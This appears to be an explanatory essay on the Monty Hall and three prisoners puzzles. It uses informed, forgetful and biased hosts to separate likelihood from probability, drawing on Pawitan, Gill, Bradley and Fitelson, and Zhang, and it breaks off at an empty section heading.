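# Likelihood and probability in reasoning about an unknown parameter: Monty Hall and the host who knows or forgets

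## The puzzles and the vocabulary of inference

The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle named after the host of the American television game show *Let's Make a Deal*. A contestant chooses one of three doors, hoping to find the car behind it. The host opens a different door to show a goat, and the contestant may then keep the first choice or switch. Textbooks use the problem to teach conditional probability. Because the car's location is fixed before the game begins, the problem also helps to separate probability from likelihood, which everyday English treats as synonyms. One can ask how probable each location is, or how probable the host's action would have been if the car were there. The second quantity is the location's likelihood, and the two questions give different sets of numbers.

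### The game and its unstated rules

Most people know the puzzle in the wording from Marilyn vos Savant's column in *Parade* magazine of 9 September 1990. Craig F. Whitaker, a reader from Columbia, Maryland, asked her to imagine a game show with three doors, a car behind one and goats behind the others. The contestant picks Door 1. The host, who knows what is behind the doors, opens Door 3, which has a goat, and offers the contestant Door 2 instead. Whitaker asked whether it is an advantage to switch. Vos Savant answered that it is, since the car has a one in three chance of being behind Door 1 and a two in three chance of being behind Door 2. People commonly think at first that switching makes no difference, because two closed doors remain and each must have an even chance.

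Read strictly, Whitaker's question describes one evening and lays down no rules. The host opened a door with a goat behind it, but did he have to? Fallis and Lewis, in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, go through the wording and find it silent on that point. It is also silent on how likely each door is to hide the car, on how the host chooses when he could open either of two doors, and on whether he had to offer the switch. The usual answer fills in the host's side as follows:

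- He always opens a door.
- He never opens the contestant's door.
- He never opens the door with the car.
- He always offers the switch.
- When the car is behind the contestant's own door, so that both other doors hide goats, he picks between them evenly, as if by tossing a coin.

The figures of one-third and two-thirds also depend on the car being equally likely to be behind any of the three doors before the host acts. To use these figures in deciding whether to switch, the contestant has to know the host's rules or have good grounds for assuming them.

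The answer depends on these conditions. Suppose the host may choose whether to offer a switch, and does so only when the contestant has already picked the car. Then everyone who accepts the offer loses. Monty Hall played this way against a reporter at his dining table in 1991 and won eight rounds in a row (Tierney, 1991, *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*). When the reporter picked a goat, Hall opened that door at once and ended the round. If the reporter had picked the car, Hall showed him a goat behind another door and let him switch away from the car.

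The rule that the host chooses evenly when he can open either of two doors draws less attention. Rosenthal (2008), in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, points out that most statements of the problem leave it implicit and that the familiar two-thirds depends on it. Gill (2010), in *The Monty Hall Problem is not a Probability Puzzle*, represents the host's choice by a probability, *q*. An *informed host* knows where the car is and always opens a door that is neither the contestant's nor the car's. If the contestant picks Door 1, this host must open Door 3 when the car is behind Door 2, and Door 2 when it is behind Door 3. He has a choice only when the car is behind Door 1, and *q* is the probability that he then opens Door 3. In the standard game, *q* is 1/2. A host with *q* = 1 opens Door 3 whenever he can. Rosenthal's "Monty Crawl" host, who is so tired that he crawls to the nearest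 door he may open, has *q* = 0 and opens Door 3 only when the car is behind Door 2.

Writers disagree about how much of this a solver may assume. Fallis and Lewis accept unstated assumptions because puzzles would be tedious if their authors spelled everything out, and readers usually see what the author intends. Where a puzzle gives no reason to favour one possibility over another, they treat the possibilities as equally likely by default. Gill objects to adding "at random" wherever a calculation needs it. He calls this habit "solution driven science" and blames it for real harm, including the wrongful conviction of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk. For a magazine puzzle, Fallis and Lewis's view seems right, since vos Savant later remarked that nearly all her critics had understood the game she meant. Gill's complaint has more force away from puzzles, where there is no author whose intentions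 could determine what to assume.

### A host who forgets, and three prisoners

In *Likelihood-based solution to the Monty Hall puzzle and a related 3-prisoner paradox*, Pawitan (2020) changes one thing about the host: he has forgotten where the car is. After the contestant picks Door 1, this *forgetful host* opens Door 2 or Door 3 at random, and he cancels the game if the car is there. Suppose he opens Door 3 and there is a goat. The contestant sees just what the original contestant saw, a goat behind Door 3 and an offer of Door 2. Should the contestant still switch? Rosenthal had already published a similar puzzle, "Monty Fall", in which the host slips on a banana peel and opens a door by accident.

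The other puzzle is about three prisoners, A, B and C, two of whom will die and one of whom will go free. A asks the guard to name one of B and C who will die, reasoning that this gives nothing away because at least one of them must die anyway. The guard names C. A's position now looks just like the contestant's, with his own fate as Door 1 and B's as Door 2, so it seems that he should exchange fates with B if he can. But suppose that B asks the matching question about A and C, and also hears that C will die. B then seems to have the same reason to exchange with A, and it is hard to see how one exchange could be good for both of them.

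Pawitan adds a version without the guard, in which A hears on the news that C is dead. Does A still have the same reason to want B's place? If not, why should it matter how he found out?

### From 1959 to 1990

The three prisoners problem predates the game show version. Martin Gardner published it in *Scientific American* in 1959, in a column about problems of "probability and ambiguity", and repeated Charles Peirce's remark that experts blunder more easily in probability than in any other branch of mathematics. Gardner took care to avoid ambiguity by stating the even-choice rule explicitly. His prisoner asks the warden to toss a coin in secret to decide which name to give if the prisoner himself is the one pardoned. Utah State University's *The Monty Hall Problem* lists two more appearances before the game show became the better-known version, in a 1965 anthology by Frederick Mosteller and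 in John Maynard Smith's 1968 book *Mathematical Ideas in Biology*.

Steve Selvin, a biostatistician at Berkeley, turned the problem into a game in a letter to *The American Statistician* in February 1975, with three boxes in place of doors and the keys to a car in one of them. Several readers wrote to say that his answer was wrong. In *On the Monty Hall Problem*, published that August, Selvin (1975) explained that his solution assumes the host knows which box holds the keys and chooses at random when he can open either of two boxes without exposing them. One correspondent, Benjamin King, had observed that the solver must make subjective judgments about how the host behaves as well as about the starting probabilities for the boxes. Monty Hall also wrote to Selvin, saying that on his show the contestant could not exchange boxes once the first one proved empty.

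By 1990 the question left out most of this. In Whitaker's letter, as *Parade* printed it, the host knows where the car is but has no stated rule to follow. Vos Savant's answer restored part of the rule by asking readers to picture a million doors and a host who "will always avoid the one with the prize", but she did not mention how he chooses when he has a choice. She estimated that she received 10,000 letters in response, most of them hostile and close to 1,000 signed by people with doctorates. Robert Sachs, a mathematician at George Mason University, wrote that showing one door to be a loser raises the probability of each of the other two to 1/2; he later apologised. When Tierney played the game with Hall under the intended rules, he won four cars in ten rounds of staying and eight in ten rounds of switching. Twenty rounds prove little, but classes at more than 1,000 schools had also tried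 the game, and Tierney reports that tens of thousands of students concluded that switching is better.

Hardly any of the angry letters objected that the problem left rules unstated. Vos Savant told Tierney that she would not have minded that objection, because it would have shown that the writer understood the problem.

### A coin, and the words for reasoning about it

The terms statisticians use for such problems are easier to understand in a simpler case. A coin on a table is either fair or has heads on both sides, and you can't tell which by looking at it from above. It lands heads on a single toss.

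The *parameter*, usually written θ, is a fixed quantity that the onlookers don't know. Here it is whether the coin is fair or two-headed. The *data*, y, are what the onlookers observe, in this case one toss landing heads. A *model* gives the probability of every possible outcome for each value of the parameter, so each value is a hypothesis about how the data arise. The whole model for the coin fits in a small table.

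| | Heads | Tails | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Two-headed coin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 3/2 | 1/2 | |

The entries are probabilities of an outcome *given* a hypothesis, and the usual notation for the top left entry is P(heads | fair). The *conditional probability* of Q given R is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of R. Under this definition, P(heads | fair) requires a probability that the coin is fair, and some statisticians deny that such a probability exists. They read the bar as "calculated on the supposition that", and some write the hypothesis as a subscript to avoid implying that it has a probability.

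Each row of the table is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it adds up to 1 because either coin must land heads or tails. Once the coin has landed heads, only the heads column matters. The numbers in that column, 1/2 and 1, are the *likelihoods* of the two hypotheses. Each is the probability of the observed data under one value of the parameter, and the data stay fixed while the parameter varies. The likelihoods add up to 3/2 here and would have added up to 1/2 had the coin landed tails, but neither total has any meaning.

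A third hypothesis makes the contrast between likelihood and probability plainer. Suppose the coin might also be a bent one that lands heads three times in four. Its likelihood after one head is 3/4, so the likelihoods now add up to 9/4, while those of the fair and two-headed coins stay at 1/2 and 1. If these were probabilities spread over the hypotheses, the bent coin's share would have to come from the other two. Loredo and Wolpert (2024), in *Bayesian inference*, note that multiplying all the likelihoods by the same positive number changes nothing that matters for inference. The information is in their ratios. The *likelihood ratio* of two-headed to fair is 1 divided by 1/2, or 2, with or without the bent coin.

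The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced "likelihood" as a technical term, and in 1922 warned readers that he was not using it "loosely as a synonym of probability". People still confuse the two. Loredo and Wolpert correct those who speak of "the likelihood of the data", explaining that likelihood belongs to the hypothesis under which the data have a probability. They suggest that "predictive" might have been a better name. Although likelihood does not give a parameter's values probabilities, Fisher wrote that it does "afford a rational basis for preferring some values" to others, in a passage quoted in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023).

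To calculate the probabilities of the hypotheses from their likelihoods, one also needs their probabilities before the toss, called *prior* probabilities. Suppose the coin was drawn at random from a bag of nine fair coins and one two-headed coin. The prior probability is then 1/10 that it is two-headed and 9/10 that it is fair. Multiplying each prior by the corresponding likelihood gives 1/10 × 1 = 2/20 for the two-headed coin and 9/10 × 1/2 = 9/20 for the fair one. Dividing both by their total, 11/20, makes them add up to 1 and gives the *posterior* probabilities, 2/11 and 9/11, which take the toss into account. This multiplication and rescaling is Bayes's theorem.

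The head favours the two-headed coin by 2 to 1, but the coin on the table is still probably fair. If the bag had held one coin of each kind, the same head would have left a probability of 1/3 that the coin was fair and 2/3 that it was two-headed. The likelihoods are the same in both cases, so they don't determine on their own which coin is more probable.

### Who gives a probability to what

Statisticians disagree about whether they can always go from a likelihood to a posterior. A *frequentist* takes probability to be the frequency of an outcome in a repeatable process, and so assigns probabilities to heads and tails but not to a fixed unknown. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) uses the example of g, the acceleration of a falling body. No experiment could make g take several values, so for a frequentist it makes no sense to ask for its probability. A *Bayesian* takes probability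 to be a degree of belief and assigns it to both hypotheses and outcomes. Laplace assigned a probability of 0.99991 to the hypothesis that his estimate of Saturn's mass, as a fraction of the Sun's, was within one per cent of the truth.

A *likelihoodist*, like a frequentist, assigns probabilities only to data under each hypothesis, but reads the likelihood ratio as the strength of the evidence for one hypothesis over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) traces this school to Ian Hacking, A. W. F. Edwards and Richard Royall. Critics object, as *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* does, that assessing evidence does not by itself tell us what to believe or do.

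A frequentist accepts the 1/10 for the bag of ten coins, because the draw can be repeated. The dispute is only about cases like the coin that someone has simply put on the table. Similarly, Whitaker says that the car is behind one of the doors, but not how it got there. A solver who starts from one-third for each door has either assumed a random draw or used a degree of belief to represent ignorance.

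In the terms used for the coin, the parameter is the door hiding the car, which can be 1, 2 or 3, and the data are the host's opening of Door 3 and the goat behind it. Pawitan treats the problem this way and gives the parameter no probability. Gill, who prefers game theory, observes that Whitaker asked for an action rather than a probability, so a solution need not mention the probability of Door 2. Can a contestant reason about the car's location well enough to choose a door without giving that location a probability? And must the contestant know how the goat came to be shown, when an informed host and a forgetful one can produce the same data?

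## What the host's action says about each door when there is no prior

Pawitan assumes only that the contestant knows nothing about where the car is, and assigns probabilities only to the host's choice of door. We can then use that choice to judge the three locations by working out what the host would do if the car were behind each door.

### The informed host

Suppose the informed host tosses a coin when the car is behind Door 1, so that he opens Door 2 or Door 3 with probability 1/2 each. If the car is behind Door 2 or Door 3, he opens the other of those two doors with probability 1.

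| Car's location | Host opens Door 1 | Host opens Door 2 | Host opens Door 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Door 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As with the coin, the likelihoods are in the columns. Once the host has opened Door 3, the likelihoods of Doors 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1 and 0. Door 2 has the highest likelihood, so it is the *maximum likelihood estimate*, the value of the parameter under which the data were most probable. The likelihood ratio of Door 2 to Door 1 is 1 divided by 1/2, or 2. If the host had opened Door 2, the estimate would have been Door 3, and its likelihood ratio to Door 1 would also have been 2. A contestant who follows the estimate therefore always switches.

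Pawitan writes that earlier solutions always used probabilistic arguments, but there was at least one exception. *The Final Solutions of Monty Hall Problem and Three Prisoners Problem* (2014) applies Fisher's maximum likelihood method and also infers that the car is behind Door 2. Pawitan goes further and applies the same calculation to a second host.

### The same goat from a forgetful host

The forgetful host opens Door 2 or Door 3 with probability 1/2 each, wherever the car is. He may therefore reveal the car, so his table needs a column for cancelled games.

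| Car's location | Opens Door 2, goat | Opens Door 3, goat | Car revealed, game cancelled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Door 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Door 3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the forgetful host opens Door 3 and reveals a goat, the likelihoods for Doors 1, 2 and 3 are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The likelihood ratio of Door 2 to Door 1 is 1, so the contestant has no reason to prefer either door. Door 1's likelihood is the same as with the informed host, but Door 2's is 1/2 instead of 1, because if the car were there, the forgetful host would have had an even chance of revealing it.

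The table needs its column for cancelled games even though this game went ahead. Deleting that column and rescaling each row to add up to 1 leaves Door 1's row at 1/2 and 1/2, but changes Door 2's to 0 and 1 and Door 3's to 1 and 0. This is the informed host's table, with its ratio of 2 in favour of Door 2 over Door 1. It leaves out what the contestant learned when the game went ahead. The game was certain to go ahead if the car was behind Door 1 but had only an even chance if the car was behind Door 2, so its going ahead favours Door 1 over Door 2 by 2 to 1. Given that the game went ahead, the host's opening Door 3 rather than Door 2 favours Door 2 over Door 1 by 2 to 1. The two ratios cancel when multiplied, so the evidence as a whole favours neither Door 1 nor Door 2 over the other.

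People who think that two closed doors must have even chances are right when the host is forgetful. Fallis and Lewis connect this intuition with a procedure, taken from a TED-Ed video about another puzzle, that crosses out every possibility the evidence contradicts and leaves the rest in their original proportions. A goat behind Door 3 rules out only the possibility that the car is there. The procedure gives the right answer for the forgetful host because the two remaining likelihoods happen to be equal. With the informed host they are 1/2 and 1, but the procedure still treats them as equal.

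Fallis and Lewis would rather teach people to ask how probable the evidence is under each possibility, which works for both hosts. But teaching the likelihoods may not be enough. *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach* distinguishes two explanations of the usual error. People may be unaware of the likelihoods, or they may know them but not adjust their other probabilities as they should.

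### A host who prefers one door

When the car is behind Door 1, the informed host may choose between Doors 2 and 3 with unequal probabilities. Let *q* again be the probability that he opens Door 3 in this case. The first row of his table then has 1 − *q* under Door 2 and *q* under Door 3. The other rows are unchanged because he has no choice in them. When he opens Door 3, the likelihoods of Doors 1, 2 and 3 are *q*, 1 and 0, and the likelihood ratio of Door 2 to Door 1 is 1/*q*.

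Because *q* cannot be more than 1, the ratio cannot be less than 1. It is 2 for the coin-tossing host, 10 if *q* is 1/10, and about 1.1 if *q* is 9/10. For Rosenthal's crawling host, *q* is 0, so Door 1 has a likelihood of 0 and the car must be behind Door 2. The ratio equals 1 only when *q* is 1, as with Fallis and Lewis's "Lazy Monty", who avoids Door 2 whenever he can because its latch is stiff. He would open Door 3 whether the car was behind Door 1 or Door 2, so opening it favours neither door.

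If the host opens Door 2 instead, the ratio of Door 3 to Door 1 is 1/(1 − *q*). The evidence is therefore weaker when he opens the door he prefers and stronger when he opens the other. If Lazy Monty opens Door 2, the car is certain to be behind Door 3. Pawitan observes that switching is never a disadvantage, whatever probability the host uses to choose. The even-choice rule matters for the familiar two-thirds, but a contestant who knows only that the host is informed can tell that the evidence will never favour Door 1 over the door on offer.

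When Lazy Monty opens Door 3, the likelihoods are 1, 1 and 0. When the forgetful host opens it and finds a goat, they are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, half as large. According to the *likelihood principle*, all the evidence that data carry about a parameter lies in the likelihood function, up to a constant factor. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing', 'evil demon'*, writes that two likelihood functions have the same evidential content if they are proportional to each other over all the parameter's values. On this principle, the contestant learns the same about the car from both hosts, although only Lazy Monty knows where it is, because the host's knowledge affects the evidence only through the probabilities in the table.

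### The law of likelihood

A ratio of 2 only compares the probabilities of the same event under two hypotheses. Treating it as a measure of evidence requires a further claim, which Hacking named the *law of likelihood* in *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965). Under this law, data favour one hypothesis over another exactly when the first makes the data more probable, and the likelihood ratio measures how strongly they favour it. Hacking offered the law as a conjecture to test by its consequences, and stressed that it relies on "mere comparisons of support".

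The idea is much older than the name. In a 1972 review of A. W. F. Edwards's book *Likelihood*, Hacking retells an example that Daniel Bernoulli published in 1777. Either a novice or a master archer has been shooting at a target, and the arrows cluster around the bull's-eye. If the novice shot them, something very improbable has happened, so the evidence strongly favours the master. Yet the story gives no probability that the master was shooting. There would be one if the two had tossed a coin for the bow, just as there would be one for the car's location if the producers had drawn its door at random. Euler objected that Bernoulli's advice was metaphysical rather than mathematical. Hacking agrees, but adds that frequentists and Bayesians have made metaphysical choices too.

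The law implies that when the informed host who tosses a coin opens Door 3, his action favours Door 2 over Door 1 with a strength of 2. When the forgetful host opens the same door, his action favours neither. Edwards, a geneticist, preferred to measure support by the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so that the support from independent pieces of data can be added. On his scale, the support for Door 2 over Door 1 is about 0.69 with the informed host and 0 with the forgetful host.

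The ratio of 2 from a single open door is well short of both benchmarks that the statistician Richard Royall proposed for the strength of evidence. *A Law of Likelihood for Composite Hypotheses* (Zhang, 2009) reports them as more than 8 for fairly strong evidence and 32 for strong evidence. The ratio grows with the number of doors. Suppose there are *n* doors, the contestant picks Door 1, and an informed host opens all the others except Door 2. If the car is behind Door 2, he had to leave that door closed. If it is behind Door 1, he could have left any of the other *n* − 1 doors closed, and when he chooses evenly the probability that he leaves Door 2 is 1/(*n* − 1). The ratio is therefore *n* − 1, which is 8 with nine doors, 32 with thirty-three, and 999,999 in vos Savant's version with a million doors.

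The million doors, which many people find convincing, matter only if the host knows where the car is. A forgetful host who chooses at random which door to leave closed has the same probability, 1/(*n* − 1), of leaving Door 2 closed whether the car is there or behind Door 1. Even if he opens 999,998 doors and by luck finds only goats, the likelihood ratio between the two doors is still 1.

Anyone who uses benchmarks like Royall's assumes that a given likelihood ratio means the same strength of evidence in every problem. By 1972 Hacking had come to doubt this, even for cases where he still accepted ranking hypotheses by their likelihoods.

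### Bradley and Fitelson's argument

Bayesians can make the same comparison while keeping their prior probabilities. The usual Bayesian argument for switching assumes that the doors are equally probable at first and that the informed host is equally likely to open either door when he has a choice. Bradley and Fitelson (2003), in *Monty Hall, Doomsday and confirmation*, call these "lottery" assumptions and note that both have been controversial. They avoid both assumptions by asking which door the host's action confirms more strongly, rather than which door is now more probable.

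One measure of how strongly evidence E confirms a hypothesis H is P(H | E)/P(H), the probability of H after the evidence divided by its probability before. By Bayes's theorem this equals P(E | H)/P(E). P(E) is the same for every door, so the comparison between doors depends only on the likelihood, P(E | H), and not on the priors, as long as they are above 0. The host opens Door 3 with probability 1 if the car is behind Door 2 and with probability *q* if it is behind Door 1. Opening Door 3 therefore confirms Door 2 more strongly than Door 1 whenever *q* is below 1.

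In this argument *q* is the contestant's degree of belief about what the host would do, whereas in Pawitan's it is a feature of the host. Requiring *q* to be below 1 is then a very weak condition, because the contestant only has to allow that the host might have opened Door 2 if the car were behind Door 1. Bradley and Fitelson derive the condition from a general rule that one should give a probability of 1 only to logical truths and 0 only to contradictions. That rule seems too strict for a contestant who has good evidence of the stiff latch and may reasonably treat *q* as 1, or negligibly less.

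The argument also depends on measuring confirmation by the ratio of the new probability to the old. Suppose a contestant starts with probabilities of 0.60, 0.05 and 0.35 for Doors 1, 2 and 3, and takes *q* to be 0.9. After the host opens Door 3, the probabilities become about 0.92, 0.08 and 0. Door 2's probability has grown by a factor of 1.7 and Door 1's by a factor of 1.5, so Door 2 has the stronger confirmation, as Bradley and Fitelson say. But Door 1's probability has risen by 0.32 and Door 2's by only 0.03, so Door 1 has the stronger confirmation if one measures it by subtraction. Bradley and Fitelson acknowledge that some measures of confirmation conflict with the law of likelihood, and a Bayesian who prefers one of those need not accept their conclusion for every set of priors.

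They took the approach from work on the Doomsday Argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to draw conclusions about how many humans there will ever be. In their miniature version, the universe will contain one, two or three people, and you learn that you are the second. That rules out a total of one. If you were equally likely to have any of the available places, the probability of being second is 1/2 with a total of two and 1/3 with a total of three, so your place favours the smaller total by 3 to 2, whatever the priors. The weak point is the assumption behind these likelihoods. Elliott Sober has argued that even the milder assumption that they fall as the total rises has implausible consequences. In the Monty Hall problem, by contrast, the host's rules fix Door 2's likelihood at 1, the highest possible value.

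### Why a ratio of 2 is not a two-thirds chance

The informed host's likelihoods of 1/2, 1 and 0 become 1/3, 2/3 and 0 when rescaled to add up to 1. These match the probabilities in the standard game only because the three doors started with equal probabilities. If the contestant knew that the producers put the car behind Door 1 in 80% of games and behind each of the others in 10%, the host's action would still favour Door 2 over Door 1 by 2 to 1, but the car would be four times as probable behind Door 1 as behind Door 2. A contestant who has no prior probabilities for the doors can't get from the likelihood ratio to a probability of 2/3.

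Pawitan's wording makes this easy to miss, because he says that switching increases "the likelihood of winning" only twofold. Most readers will take that to mean the chance of winning the car, which his model does not give. In the technical sense, a likelihood belongs to a value of the parameter, and the phrase could be shorthand for the likelihood of Door 2, since switching wins exactly when the car is there. But Doors 1 and 2 have likelihoods of 1/2 and 1 whatever the contestant does, so switching increases neither.

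The ambiguity also affects his case for switching. He grants that a twofold increase is not enormous, but argues that switching is worthwhile because a car is so much better than a goat. The contestant is playing for the same car with either door, so its value can't help to choose between them. To weigh the car's value by the chance of winning it, as in an ordinary bet, the contestant needs a probability.

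### "The car is behind Door 2 or Door 3"

Popular explanations of the puzzle often begin by grouping the two doors that the contestant did not pick. The claim that the car is behind one of them, meaning that the first pick was wrong, is a *composite hypothesis*, which covers more than one value of the parameter. The informed host's table does not give a single probability that the host opens Door 3 under this hypothesis. The probability is 1 if the car is behind Door 2 and 0 if it is behind Door 3, and the hypothesis does not specify which of the two doors hides the car.

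Adding the two likelihoods does not solve the problem. It would give 1 for "Door 2 or Door 3", but it would also give 3/2 for "Door 1 or Door 2", and a probability cannot exceed 1. Fisher recognised this difference between likelihood and probability. In *The Logic of Inductive Inference* (1935), he also mentioned an attempt by the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson to extend likelihood from single hypotheses to classes of them, but said he was not concerned with it there.

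One can average the likelihoods instead, which requires weights. Let *w* be the probability that the car is behind Door 2, given that it is behind Door 2 or Door 3. The composite hypothesis then has a likelihood of *w* × 1 + (1 − *w*) × 0 = *w*, and the ratio of this to Door 1's likelihood, *q*, is *w*/*q*. In the standard game, with *w* and *q* both 1/2, the ratio is 1, so the open door is no evidence about whether the first pick was right, even though it favours Door 2 over Door 1 by 2 to 1. With the forgetful host, the composite hypothesis has a likelihood of *w*/2 and Door 1 has a likelihood of 1/2. Equal weights make the ratio 1/2, so the goat is evidence that the first pick was right. These results are useful, but they depend on *w*, a probability for the car's location, and Pawitan set out to avoid using such probabilities.

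Weights are unnecessary when every possibility within a composite hypothesis has the same likelihood. After the forgetful host has revealed a goat behind Door 3, Door 1 and Door 2 each have a likelihood of 1/2, so "Door 1 or Door 2" also has a likelihood of 1/2, whatever the weights. Royall accepted comparisons of this kind but held that the law of likelihood does not otherwise apply to composite hypotheses.

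Edwards was content with the restriction because he thought that a disjunction of hypotheses was not itself a hypothesis. A crystal may have one refractive index or another, but no scientist proposes that it has "one or the other". Hacking replied that there is no good way to tell real hypotheses from manufactured ones, and that scientists do ask about whole families of possibilities. The Monty Hall problem supports Hacking, because "my first pick was wrong" is a natural hypothesis for a contestant to consider.

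Zhang proposes including such hypotheses without weights by giving each one the highest likelihood of any of its members. He derives this rule from two axioms. First, if every value in one hypothesis has a higher likelihood than every value in another, the data support the first over the second. Second, if the data support a hypothesis over a rival, they also support anything that hypothesis implies over the same rival. In one of his examples, a new treatment succeeded in nine of 17 patients, while the standard treatment was believed to succeed in about 20 per cent of cases. Under Zhang's rule, the data support "better than 20 per cent" over "20 per cent or worse" by a factor of 91, without any prior for the success rate.

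The rule works less well on the informed host. When he opens Door 3, the highest likelihood within "Door 2 or Door 3" is 1, against 1/2 for Door 1, so the data support "my first pick was wrong" by 2 to 1. The result is the same when he opens Door 2, so the contestant knows before the host acts that his action will count as evidence against the first pick. It is hard to see how an action can be evidence for a claim that every possible action would have supported equally.

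*Uncertainty analysis and composite hypothesis under the likelihood paradigm* (2015) points out a further difficulty with ratios of these maximum values. Unlike ordinary likelihood ratios, they do not multiply across independent sets of data. Suppose the host opens Door 3, shows the goat and closes the door again. The car stays where it is, and a second informed host, who has not seen what the first one did, opens Door 2. By Zhang's rule, each host's action on its own supports "my first pick was wrong" by 2 to 1, which would make 4 to 1 if the ratios multiplied. But the contestant has now seen goats behind both of the other doors, so the car must be behind Door 1, the first pick.

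## What changes when the car's location is given a probability

A contestant who starts with a prior probability for each door can work out how probable it is that the first pick was wrong, by the same multiplication and rescaling as for the coin. To compare the two closed doors, it is quicker to use *odds*, which are one probability divided by another:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

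This follows from dividing Bayes's theorem for Door 2 by Bayes's theorem for Door 1. The overall probability of what the host did is the same in both, so it cancels.

### Both hosts with equal priors

If each door starts with a probability of 1/3, the prior odds between any two doors are 1 to 1, so the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio. Alvarado (2024), in *What's So Hard about the Monty Hall Problem?*, cancels the priors and gets odds of 2 to 1 in favour of switching when the host is informed. With the forgetful host, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds are even.

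| | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Likelihood, informed host | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior, informed host | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Likelihood, forgetful host | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Posterior, forgetful host | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Rosenthal calls the general rule the Proportionality Principle. If several possibilities start out equally probable, their probabilities after the evidence are proportional to their likelihoods. Suppose either Alice or Betty is in the shower, with equal probability, and Alice always sings but Betty sings only a quarter of the time. If you hear singing, the likelihoods are 1 and 1/4, so the probability that it is Alice is 4/5. So when the priors are equal, a Bayesian and a likelihoodist rank the possibilities in the same order.

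When the forgetful host shows a goat, the probability that the car is behind Door 1 rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although he was never going to open that door. Before he opens a door, there is a 1/3 chance that he will reveal the car, which would lower Door 1's probability to 0, and a 2/3 chance that he will reveal a goat, which would raise it to 1/2. The weighted average of these results, 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2, is 1/3, the same as the prior. A prior always equals an average of this kind, so if one outcome would lower a probability, another must raise it.

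Rosenthal also gets even chances for the host who slips on a banana peel. Pynes (2013), in *If Monty Hall Falls or Crawls*, argues instead that this puzzle is logically equivalent to the original, and he offers a modified version in which the chances are even. The answer depends on whether the host could have fallen against the door with the car. Rosenthal writes that the door "just happens" to have no car behind it, which suggests that the host could have, and in that case the chances are even.

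### Gill's three propositions

Gill separates the claim that switching wins two times in three into three propositions, all about a host who knows where the car is. People often state the claim as if it were a single result.

| | Assumption | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | The first pick has a probability of 1/3 of being right | A contestant who always switches wins with probability 2/3 |
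| Proposition 2 | The car is equally likely to be behind each door | Whichever door the host has opened, switching wins with probability at least 1/2 |
| Proposition 3 | The car is equally likely to be behind each door, and the host chooses evenly when he has a choice | Whichever door the host has opened, switching wins with probability 2/3 |

Proposition 1 has a short proof. Once the host has shown one goat, the two closed doors hide the car and the other goat, so switching wins exactly when staying would lose. Staying wins with probability 1/3, so always switching wins with probability 2/3. Monty Hall gave this argument in his letter to Selvin. The proof works for any value of *q*, the probability that the host opens Door 3 when the car is behind Door 1. The producers do not have to hide the car at random either, if the contestant picks the first door by throwing a fair die, because that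 pick has a 1/3 chance of being right wherever the car is. But the 2/3 is an *unconditional* probability, an average over all games, whichever door the host opens. The chance of winning by switching may be different in the games where he opens Door 3.

Proposition 2 is about that *conditional* probability. With equal priors, the posterior odds on Door 2 against Door 1 equal the likelihood ratio, 1/*q*, so switching wins with probability 1/(1 + *q*), which is at least 1/2 because *q* is at most 1. If the host opens Door 2 instead, switching wins with probability 1/(2 − *q*), which is also at least 1/2. Gill credits the result to J. P. Morgan and three colleagues, who in 1991 rebuked vos Savant for not using conditional probability. *Monty Hall problem revisited once more* (2018) derives the same range, from certainty when *q* is 0 to 1/2 when *q* is 1. It adds that knowing the host's bias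 does not help a contestant who has to decide before the host opens a door.

Lazy Monty, who avoids Door 2 whenever he can, shows how the two kinds of probability fit together. In two games out of three, the car is behind Door 1 or Door 2. He then opens Door 3, and switching wins half the time. In the other third, the car is behind Door 3, so he has to open Door 2, and switching always wins. The overall chance of winning by switching is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 = 2/3, which agrees with Proposition 1.

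Gill also concludes from Proposition 2 that no strategy wins more often than always switching. A contestant's overall chance of winning is an average over the possible situations, each consisting of a first pick and an opened door. Switching wins with a probability of at least 1/2 in every situation, so a contestant who stayed in some of them could not do better and might do worse.

Proposition 3 follows if we put *q* = 1/2 into 1/(1 + *q*). Gill prefers a proof by symmetry, which he learned from the mathematician Boris Tsirelson on Wikipedia's discussion pages. If the contestant also picks a door at random, nothing about the game depends on how the doors are numbered, so switching must have the same chance of winning for all six combinations of a picked door and an opened door. By Proposition 1 the average of these six chances is 2/3, so each is 2/3.

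Propositions 1 and 3 are easy to confuse because the number 2/3 appears in both. Gill points out that Selvin calculated the unconditional probability in his first letter and the conditional one in his second, and did not seem to notice the difference. In the first letter, Selvin listed nine equally probable combinations of the car's location and the contestant's pick. Alvarado shows how such a list can mislead when its rows are not equally probable. In three of the nine rows the first pick is right, so the host can open either of two doors. Splitting each of these rows in two gives twelve rows, and switching wins in six and loses in six. The six winning rows have a probability of 1/9 each and the six losing rows only 1/18 each, so switching wins with probability 2/3, although counting the rows suggests an even chance.

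Wikipedia's editors have argued at length over whether Proposition 1 or Proposition 3 is the proper solution to vos Savant's problem. Gill notes that writers mention Proposition 2 only occasionally, but it is probably the most useful of the three to a contestant looking at an open Door 3. It applies after the host has acted, and the contestant doesn't need to know *q* or give it a prior. It does assume that the car is equally likely to be behind each door.

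### When the evidence favours one door and the odds favour the other

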